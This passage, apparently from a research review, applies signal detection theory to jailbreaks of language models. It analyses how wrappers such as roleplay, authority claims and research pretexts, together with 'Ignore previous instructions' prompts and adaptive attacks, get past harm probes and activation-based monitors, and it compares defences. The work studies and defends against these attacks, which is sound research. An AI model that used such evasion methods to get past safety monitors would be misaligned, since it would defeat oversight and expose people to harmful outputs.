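| Safety heads | 34.0% | 75% |
| Continuation heads | 11.2% | 44% |
| Random heads | 15.6% | 58% |

The way the researchers defined the two groups explains the direction of these changes, but not how large they are compared with the changes from random heads. Amplifying the heads had larger effects. The attack succeeded on 64.2% of AdvBench requests with three continuation heads at five times their normal strength, and on 4.4% with three safety heads at that strength.

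If continuation heads push towards an answer whatever the request, strengthening them has the same effect as raising the threshold for refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it didn't test harmless requests under the attack. The heads might instead weaken the influence of evidence that a request is harmful.

The safety heads also seem to do different things in the two models. Deng and colleagues varied the strength of these heads and asked each model whether requests were harmful. In LLaMA-2, disabling the heads reduced correct verdicts on harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so they appear to help the model recognize harm. Amplifying them fivefold raised correct verdicts to 96.2% but also raised false alarms on harmless requests from 0.2% to 2.0%. With amplification, d′ went from 4.1 to 3.8 while c fell from 0.83 to 0.14, so the main effect was to make LLaMA-2 more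 likely to call a request harmful.

Qwen2.5 still gave correct verdicts 97.1% of the time when its safety heads were disabled, but only 44.6% of the time when they were amplified fivefold. The researchers conclude that these heads promote refusal, since a push towards refusing words would also produce the answer "No", as in the reply inversion task. Competition between continuation and safety heads is therefore a more plausible mechanism for a criterion shift in Qwen2.5 than in LLaMA-2, where weakening the safety heads may also impair the model's ability to recognize harm.

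## Testing whether a harm score predicts successful attacks

A harm score can separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to predict which attacks will work. The usual check compares scores on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a harm AUROC. Testing whether the score predicts success requires comparing harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully with those it didn't, which gives an outcome AUROC. At 0.5, the score predicts success no better than chance, and below 0.5, successful attacks tend to score as less harmful than failed ones. Luo and colleagues measured both on the same prompts and found a high harm AUROC but an outcome AUROC far below 0.5.

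### The same score on both tests

A wrapper can change both the text of a prompt and the position where a score is measured. To keep the position fixed, Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors, which act like extra tokens, into the system section of Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. They measured how much attention 20 selected heads directed to these vectors from the last token of the prompt. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts then turned the measurements into a score between 0 and 1.

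They scored 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Each goal was scored both plain and in one of five wrappers: a roleplay, a claim of authority, a simulated unfiltered assistant, a dictated opening or a research pretext. Llama answered the prompts without the inserted vectors, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged whether the answers were harmful. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the harm AUROCs.

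| Measure | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals answered harmfully | 5% | 27% |
| Harm AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| d′ of the score | 2.15 | 1.21 |
| Outcome AUROC | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The wrappers made harmful answers more common while lowering the harm scores of harmful prompts. The outcome AUROC of 0.220 means a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. With 27 successes the estimate is rough, but its 95% interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is well below 0.5. The paper's averages also imply that the wrappers lowered the scores of harmful goals by about 0.22 and raised those of harmless goals by about 0.03, so they didn't simply lower every score.

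The reversal also appeared in a version that measured attention to the system section without inserting any vectors, which had an outcome AUROC of 0.149. Part of the effect came from differences between wrappers, because the more successful wrappers tended to produce lower scores. Removing each wrapper's average raised the outcome AUROC to 0.333, still below 0.5.

Results for seven stronger attacks were mixed. The outcome AUROC was 0.19 for GCG and 0.20 for AutoDAN, but 0.48 for PAIR and for many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Of the 23 combinations of model, attack and judge that the researchers counted, 12 had an interval entirely below 0.5 and none had one entirely above it. However, the combinations share so many goals that they amount to only about 2.5 independent tests.

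### Converting AUROC to d′

For two bell curves, *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the area under the ROC curve as

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Here μ is the distance between the centres and σ is the width of the signal curve, both in standard deviations of the no-signal curve. If the curves are equally wide, σ is 1 and μ is d′, so

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

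The score's d′ was 2.15 for the plain prompts (z(0.936) = 1.52) and 1.21 for the wrapped prompts (z(0.803) = 0.85), a loss of about 44% of its sensitivity.

If the widths differ, the same formula gives d_a, which allows for unequal widths, unlike d′ from a single pair of refusal rates. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments where two conditions differed only in bias. Both d′ and an AUROC calculated without assuming bell curves often showed a false difference in sensitivity, while d_a showed one much less often. The conversion still assumes that the scores could be rescaled so that both groups form bell curves.

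### Whether the model lost sensitivity too

The fall in d′ is about large enough for blindness to explain the rise in harmful answers. If the score measured the model's own evidence of harm, and the threshold for refusing stayed fixed relative to harmless requests, losing 0.95 of d′ would raise the share of harmful goals that get a harmful answer from 5% to 24%, close to the observed 27%. But raising the threshold by about one standard deviation, with no loss of evidence, would produce the same increase.

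The score's d′ depends on the classifier as well as the model. When Luo and colleagues used all 1,024 attention heads instead of 20, the harm AUROC on the wrapped prompts was 0.882, for a d′ of 1.68 rather than 1.21. The model had processed the same prompts, so the difference comes entirely from how the researchers read its activity.

The type of classifier also matters. Three types reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on prompts like those they were trained on, but averaged 0.75, 0.64 and 0.55 on less familiar prompts, such as translations and paraphrases. A classifier trained on plain prompts can miss harm that the model still represents in another form.

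Keeping the inserted vectors in a fixed position doesn't solve this problem, because the attention to them comes from the last token of the prompt, where activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A wrapper that moved only the criterion could therefore lower the score. Wrapper text also draws attention away from the system section, whose share fell from 38% on plain prompts to 23% on wrapped ones. The ranking was still reversed after a correction for this, but the lost attention may have contributed to the fall in harm AUROC.

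Encoded prompts are a more extreme case. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, the harm score's AUROC was 0.85–0.89, but it fell to 0.50–0.52, roughly chance, when they encoded the harmless ones too. The score had been detecting the encoding, which a simple character count could do almost perfectly. It doesn't detect harm in encoded text, though the model itself might.

### Why successful attacks get lower scores

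The attacks that worked were those with the weakest sign of harm. Both blindness and a raised threshold for refusing would produce this reversed ranking, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

In the worked example, attack A raises the cut-off and attack B weakens the evidence from harmful requests. Under either attack, the model answers the half of the harmful requests with the weakest evidence and refuses the rest. The outcome AUROC would therefore be 0 for a perfect measure of that evidence, and 0.17 for a measure with random error as large as the variation between requests. Transmission loss would also make answered requests tend to score lower than refused ones, as long as the weakened signal still influenced the decision.

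The ranking was also reversed for plain harmful prompts, which had no jailbreak to blind the model or move its threshold. Only five of those prompts succeeded, so their outcome AUROC of 0.128 is imprecise. Using all the attention heads improved harm detection but made the reversal stronger, with an outcome AUROC of 0.087. We would expect this if the model refuses according to the evidence of harm and the larger set of heads measures that evidence better.

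Luo and colleagues found the same pattern across individual heads. Heads that better separated harmful from harmless prompts tended more strongly to rank successful attacks below failed ones (correlation −0.85). When they simulated outcomes that depended only on whether the overall score exceeded a threshold, the correlation averaged −0.71, so they describe the pattern as mostly mechanical.

If the wrappers worked by hiding harm, we might expect the goals whose scores fell most to be the ones that succeeded. Among the 95 goals that Llama refused when asked plainly, the change in score barely predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.421, where 0.5 is chance. The score inside the wrapper was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.254. The weak link between the change and success is only weak evidence against blindness, because the change combines the errors of two scores.

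Some goals may be milder than others, so they look less harmful and models answer them more readily. Scores taken from Qwen2.5-7B had an outcome AUROC of 0.172 for Llama's answers, about as far below 0.5 as the AUROC of Llama's own scores. The low scores must therefore partly reflect something about the prompts that affects both models' scores, rather than a failure specific to Llama. But mildness doesn't fully explain the result, because the wrapped score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the plain score.

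A more informative test would compare plain and wrapped harmful requests with the same harm score, measured at the request. The model should refuse both kinds equally often if the wrapper only weakens the evidence of harm, but refuse the wrapped ones less often if the wrapper raises the cut-off or weakens the signal at a later stage. This test needs an accurate score. If wrapped requests have weaker evidence overall, those that match plain requests on a noisy score will often have scored high by chance, so the model would refuse them less often even if the cut-off hadn't changed.

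### What a harm filter blocks

The reversed ranking matters for anyone who uses a harm score to block prompts. Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, and it blocked 5.7% in a separate check. Among the wrapped harmful prompts, the same threshold blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only four of the 27 (14.8%) that would have succeeded.

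The filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have for the same share of harmless prompts blocked. But 35% of the prompts that passed the filter got harmful answers, compared with 27% of prompts before filtering, so passing the filter was no sign that an attack would fail.

The reversed ranking accounted for only about a quarter of the successful attacks that the filter missed. By the researchers' estimate, the filter would have missed 53% of them even without a wrapper, and another 23% passed because wrappers lowered scores generally. At a lower threshold, meant to block 10% of harmless prompts, the reversed ranking accounted for 53% of the misses.

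*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe with a harm AUROC of 0.933 on plain prompts, almost the same as Luo and colleagues' score. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. But it blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to get past the defences, because they all scored below its threshold. No harmless prompts were put through the same attack, so this result can't show whether the probe got worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or all the scores fell together.

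### Scores trained on success

Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the attacks' outcomes to predict success directly, using the same internal measurements as the harm score. It reached an outcome AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts. These measurements therefore contained the information needed to predict success before the model began its answer, even though the harm score ranked the attacks the wrong way round.

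Some of that performance came from recognising which wrapper a prompt used. A baseline using only each wrapper's success rate reached about 0.77. The trained classifier still scored 0.875 on wrappers absent from its training data. On a more varied set of jailbreaks, it scored only 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a method using only the prompt's words. The results also depend on the judge. Qwen3-14B judged only 14 of the 27 successes to be successful, and with its labels the researchers could no longer tell whether the classifier predicted anything beyond the wrapper's success rate.

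*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* tested such predictions on a wider range of attacks. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complex combinations of activations. When the training data included every attack method, accuracy was over 80% in three of the five models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

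The probes did much worse on attacks left out of training. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, and the non-linear probes had no clear advantage. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. However, accuracy depends on the probe's cut-off. A new attack that shifted every score in the same direction could push accuracy below 50% even if the probe still ranked successful attempts above failed ones. The outcome AUROC for each new attack would show whether the cut-off was misplaced or the probe failed to predict success.

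Non-linear probes had a clearer advantage when used to edit activations. The researchers changed activations in a middle layer until the probe predicted either success or failure, then tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. The figures are averages over five models.

| Probe used for the edit | Compliance after editing towards success | Compliance after editing towards failure |
|---|---|---|
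| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Without an edit, compliance was 21.0%. The features the non-linear probes found can therefore affect the model's behaviour. But a probe trained to predict success may detect that evidence of harm is missing, that the threshold for refusing is high, or that the model is about to answer, and editing any of these could change compliance. The researchers checked for side effects with general-knowledge questions, as Ball and colleagues did, but these questions would not reveal an overall change in the model's willingness to refuse.

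Measurements taken while the model is answering, such as the margin Park and colleagues tracked, can also rank outcomes correctly, but they partly reflect an outcome that is already under way.

### Differences between identically trained models

Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on chance events in training that can't be detected from the prompt alone. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models from 25 mixtures of pretraining data. They did three separate pretraining runs on each mixture, then made two safety-trained versions of each resulting model, using the same examples in a different order. They sampled 20 responses from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often pairs of models failed to refuse each prompt.

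| What the two models share | Correlation between their non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for sampling noise. The correlation between two runs on the same data was only slightly higher than between runs on different data. When two models came from the same pretraining run, the same one of 91 attack templates was the most successful on both in 67% of pairs. When they came from different runs on the same data, this happened in only 27% of pairs. Even repeating a run with the same random seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, because small differences in the computation add up during training.

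The automatic judge often mistook refusals for compliance. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28% but left the gap between same-run and different-run pairs almost unchanged. The researchers also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand and again found that models from the same run agreed more than models from different runs.

To find out what differs inside the models, Chang and colleagues edited one model's activations along the refusal direction just before the answer. For each prompt, they matched the model's refusal score, relative to its own average and spread, to that of a model from another run. This barely changed the average refusal rate but altered which prompts the model refused. Over 12 such edits, the two models' agreement on which prompts to refuse rose on average 49% of the way from the usual level for separate runs to the level for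 models from the same run. When they assigned the borrowed scores to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before.

About half of the difference between runs therefore depends on a single number per prompt, at least in these 1-billion-parameter models. The edit can't show whether one model recognises harm that the other misses or refuses on weaker evidence, since either would change the refusal score. Scores along the harmfulness direction did not predict which model would refuse a prompt. But those scores mostly reflected the last token of the request, so the models may still differ in how well they recognise harm.

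## Choosing defences for each kind of failure

A defence works best when it fixes the part of the process that failed. If a jailbreak has raised the model's threshold for refusing, lowering it again may be enough. If the model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, a defence can detect that recognition in the activations or retrain the model to refuse when it recognises harm. If the prompt keeps the model from recognising the harm, another safeguard has to detect it, such as a separate classifier or a check on the answer.

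### The cost of a lower threshold

Any model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. How many more harmless requests it then refuses depends on its sensitivity, as these figures for two curves of equal width show.

| d′ | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 1% | 75% |

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A model with a d′ of 2 that refuses 75% of the harmful requests will also refuse about 123 harmless ones for each harmful one it refuses. With a d′ of 3, it will refuse about 13.

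Lowering the threshold is the right fix for attack A in the worked example, which raised it from 1.645 to 3.29 without changing d′. Moving it back restores the original refusal rates for wrapped requests, 95% for harmful ones and 5% for harmless ones. But a system prompt, the easiest way to lower the threshold, applies to every request. The same shift would move the threshold for plain requests from 1.645 to 0, and the model would then refuse half of the harmless ones. The fix avoids these extra refusals only if it affects wrapped requests alone, for example through training on harmful and harmless requests inside the wrapper.

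Anthropic's recent models illustrate this trade-off. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with conservatively tuned safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers the request, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. Anthropic later redeployed the model with a new cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

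Anthropic started with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every query. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the classifier's threshold would also have reduced that number, so the drop doesn't by itself show better discrimination. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, which suggests that discrimination improved, but the announcement doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change.

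A developer can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement. If vetted users rarely make harmful requests, a higher threshold for refusing them lets through few harmful requests and allows many harmless ones that would otherwise be refused.

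### Reading harm directly

When a model recognises that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a defence can act on that recognition directly. One approach is to prompt the model to judge the request in words before answering. Another is Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues that measures harmfulness from the model's activations and flags any request whose harmfulness belief score falls on the harmful side.

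Latent Guard flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. All of these prompts were harmful, so both figures are hit rates. If the two detectors had the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard's d′ would be about 1.6 higher. If Latent Guard also flags more harmless requests written in a persuasive style than Llama Guard 3 does, part of the gap in hit rates comes from a lower threshold. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't flag everything, but those requests weren't written in a persuasive style.

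Across all the jailbreak methods, Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3, so its advantage on some attacks was small or absent. It should be weakest against jailbreaks that lower the harm reading itself, since it relies on that reading alone. But it should still work after malicious fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, because the harm reading survived that training.

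*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines more readings: the refusal score at the last token in every layer and the outputs of non-linear harm classifiers at several tokens. Its detector classifies by a vote of 50 small decision trees and needs no second language model. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded without and with the detector.

| Model | PAIR | Malware requests | "Ignore previous instructions" prompts |
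|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% → 6% | 91% → 4% | 50% → 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% → 9% | 9% → 5% | 43% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36% → 10% | 24% → 10% | 50% → 40% |

Prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions may contain little harmful content for a detector to find, which would explain the results in the last column. The PAIR results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because its decision trees were trained on other PAIR prompts. AlignTree caused no extra refusals on four sets of commonsense questions, though none of these were borderline requests.

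Good detection of harm doesn't guarantee good protection. Luo and colleagues' harm filter blocked mainly attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Reconnecting harm to refusal

The alternative to a separate detector is to retrain the model so that recognising harm leads to refusal. *HARC* does this with what it calls a coupling loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For each harmful prompt, it measures two cosine similarities. One, p_harm, compares the activation at the end of the request with the harmfulness direction. The other, p_ref, compares the activation just before the answer with the refusal direction. The penalty is

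L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here m is a target value, and the penalty is zero once both similarities reach m. For harmless prompts, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both similarities down to zero or below. The same penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the directions for answers. Two more terms keep the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's and train the model to refuse harmful ones.

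This loss raises each reading separately on harmful prompts and lowers each on harmless ones. No term makes one reading depend on the other, so the method could work partly by improving recognition of harm. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, as intended.

The table compares HARC with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is the average over PAIR, persuasive rewriting, DeepInception and CodeAttack. Capability is an average over five standard tests.

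| Method | Attack success | CodeAttack alone | XSTest requests refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Training on refusal examples | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| Bending harmful representations (RepBend) | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% | 0.551 |
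| Adding a refusal direction when a condition is met (CAST) | 35.5% | 34.3% | 28.3% | 0.559 |
| HARC with preference training | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.660 |

Preference training stopped slightly more attacks than HARC but made the model refuse almost half of the safe XSTest requests. A rough calculation separates the two effects. If every attack that failed counts as a hit and every XSTest refusal as a false alarm, preference training raised d′ by about 0.1 and HARC raised it by about 1.7. Preference training therefore acted almost entirely as a lower threshold. (The XSTest requests had no jailbreak wrapper, so these are not true d′ values for either condition.)

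Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B. HARC cut average attack success from 63.2% to 13.3% and XSTest refusals from 9.1% to 2.6%, with capability almost unchanged. RepBend lowered attack success to 1.9% on the same model but refused every XSTest request.

The paper compares HARC with training on refusal examples that used the same prompts, and presents this as isolating the effect of the coupling loss. But the refusal training also lacked HARC's term that keeps harmless replies close to the original, and that term could explain part of HARC's low over-refusal.

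Defence against CodeAttack improved least, which fits the earlier evidence that Llama barely represents those prompts as harmful. The training prompts, which came from an earlier defence's collection of harmful requests and from ordinary chat, probably taught the model little about harm presented as code. *HARC* instead attributes the result to activations at right angles to both directions, which it argues provide almost no training signal. That explanation can't be right as stated, because a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and brought the other three attacks below 1%.

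The paper didn't test HARC against attacks designed to defeat it. Anyone with access to the weights can also undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Editing activations while the model runs avoids retraining, but the repair edits described earlier could make a model refuse most harmless requests, and CAST's results suggest the same risk.

### When the prompt hides the harm

If a model fails to recognise a prompt as harmful, a detector built on the model's own representation of that prompt will miss the harm too. *Beyond the Prompt* tested a detector of this kind on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. The detector used only the prompt, and it cut the average success rate of nine types of attack from 63.3% to 11.3%. But one type, which mixes blanks into the request for the model to fill in, still succeeded 63.4% of the time.

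Adding a second reading, from the blank answer positions, cut that attack's success to 8.6% and the average to 3.3%. Refusals on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. Assuming equally wide distributions, stopping that many more attacks by lowering the threshold alone would have raised these refusals to nearly 30%, so the second reading improved discrimination. In another diffusion model, Dream-7B, however, ReNeLLM prompts still succeeded 87% of the time with both readings.

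Models that write one token after another have no blank answer positions to read, so a monitor has to follow the answer as it appears. The most detailed account of such a system in a deployed model is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It builds on an older design that had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers had got past that design either by scattering fragments of a harmful request across a longer text or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt.

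The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with its prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, and dropped the separate answer classifier. Paid attackers then found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system. A vulnerability counted as serious if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

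Disguising the request and answer also made the model less useful to attackers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but 49% and 32.3% under two disguises. Because the size of the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that lower performance less.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then added a linear probe that reads activations from all layers of the protected model as the model generates text. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so the training gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens so a single odd token can't trigger the probe. The probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

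On recorded jailbreaks, the probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain the gain.

Signal detection theory shows that a second detector helps more when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose we add the scores of two detectors that each have a d′ of 2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each detector alone catches 37% of harmful requests. The sum catches 69% if their errors are independent, 49% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 37% if they always make the same errors. A second detector that misses the same prompts therefore adds little, however accurate it is on other prompts.

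In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system then flags queries based on a weighted sum of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have done without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the rate among people asking about biology could be far higher.

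Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, made some 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the old system's rate they would have found about four, so the final system is probably better, but one vulnerability is too few to measure the improvement well. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. An intermediate version had passed a similar test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

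### Separating a request from its framing

Another way to handle disguised requests is to separate what a user asks for from how they ask. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call these the goal and the framing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that some shared a goal but differed in framing, and others shared a framing but differed in goal. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into a goal part and a framing part. Training made the goal parts more similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing parts more similar for prompts with the same framing.

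Their detector uses only the framing part. It learns the normal range from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt beyond the 95th percentile of that range, so it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts by design. The main comparison was with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for one activation pattern typical of harmful content and another typical of jailbreaks. With the layer chosen separately for each model, accuracy rose from 66% to 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 73% to 80% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 75% to 76% in Llama 3 8B. (The paper also reports better accuracy than Llama Guard. However, Llama Guard's scores there are what a test on harmful prompts alone would produce and the new detector's are not, so the comparison may not be like for like.)

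The separation of framing from goal is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing part, and the goal explained 18%. The detector may therefore respond to harmful goals as well as to unusual framing.

If the separation were complete, the method would detect wrappers rather than harm. It could then catch attacks whose harm the model fails to detect, but a novelist's elaborate, harmless roleplay might trigger it too. It may therefore be safer to use the method to choose which prompts a more accurate classifier should check than to refuse every prompt it flags.

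### Judging the answer instead of the intent

Training can also reduce a model's reliance on how a request is presented. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. An older OpenAI model, o3, had learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

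The new training scores the answer. One grader rates its safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer might have a helpfulness h of 1 and a safety s of 0, for a total score of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 because it is safe but barely helpful. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6. Helpfulness includes suggesting safe alternatives, so a response that offers them can score higher than a flat refusal.

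On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions. The model with this training was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On the biological prompts, it was more helpful than the other model but no safer.

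This should help most when a prompt hides the user's purpose but the answer would be openly dangerous. It can't help if the model also fails to recognise the danger in its own answer, as might happen with coded language. The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic rather than jailbreak attacks, so it is uncertain how much this would help against wrappers.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

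Most tests of detectors use attacks designed to defeat the model, not the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for prompts that defeat both. In its original tests, JBShield held attack success to 0% in some settings, including against an attack its developers had modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger adaptive attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama 3 8B. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't prevent this.

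JBShield takes each reading from a single layer and does not monitor the other layers. Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks refusal readings at several layers and tokens, and flags combinations that neither harmless nor plainly harmful prompts produce. An attacker must therefore suppress refusal while keeping all these readings consistent. Derya and Sunar's best adaptive attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

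Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rate of one activation-based detector almost to zero. Their own method tracks, layer by layer, which harmless prompts a new prompt most resembles. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. It caught 85% of jailbreaks from an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B.

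Both of these newer results, like JBShield's 0%, come from the detectors' own designers, and other attackers may succeed more often. The tests also assume an attacker who can see the model's weights and the detector. Users of a proprietary model can't see either, but they can still try many prompts and keep the ones that work.

Repeated attempts leave a pattern that checking prompts one at a time can't detect. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing the activations from a whole batch of prompts with those from traffic known to be free of attacks. The main difficulty is that normal prompts dilute the signal from attacks. If attacks make up a share p of a batch of N prompts, and their average score is d′ standard deviations higher than normal, the batch average rises by about p × d′ × √N standard errors. With a d′ of 1 and attacks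 making up 1% of traffic, it takes 100,000 prompts to produce a clear shift of about three standard errors. For a single account where half of the prompts are attacks, 40 prompts are enough.

The proposed test learns which features of the activations differ, rather than just comparing averages. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks better than standard tests. But a batch result arrives after the model has answered some of the prompts, so the test is better suited to investigating accounts and updating detectors than to blocking a single request.

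### From test results to a defence

1. Start with the four-cell refusal test. If the wrapper lowered refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and internal readings still separate the two groups both at the request and just before the answer, lower the threshold for that type of wrapper. Use borderline harmless requests to measure the cost.
2. If the harm reading at the request survives but the difference just before the answer is much weaker, treat the problem as transmission loss. A detector on the request's activations is the quicker remedy. Retraining in the style of HARC is the longer-term one.
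3. If even a probe retrained on wrapped examples can't find the harm at the request, don't rely on the model's reading of the prompt. Use a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, and train the model on harmful and harmless requests in that form or on the safety of its answers. If the harm reading returns while the model writes, a probe on the answer is a cheap addition.
4. If one attack causes several failures, improve recognition first, then its link to refusal, and set the threshold last, because the best threshold depends on the sensitivity that the other repairs achieve.
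5. If different attacks cause different failures, combine detectors that make different errors. A probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier are a reasonable pair.
6. If the weights aren't available or the tests disagree, begin with the classifier that reads the whole exchange, since it doesn't depend on knowing which part of the model failed.
7. Repeat the refusal test with the defence in place, including harmless requests in the wrapper and attacks designed to defeat that defence.
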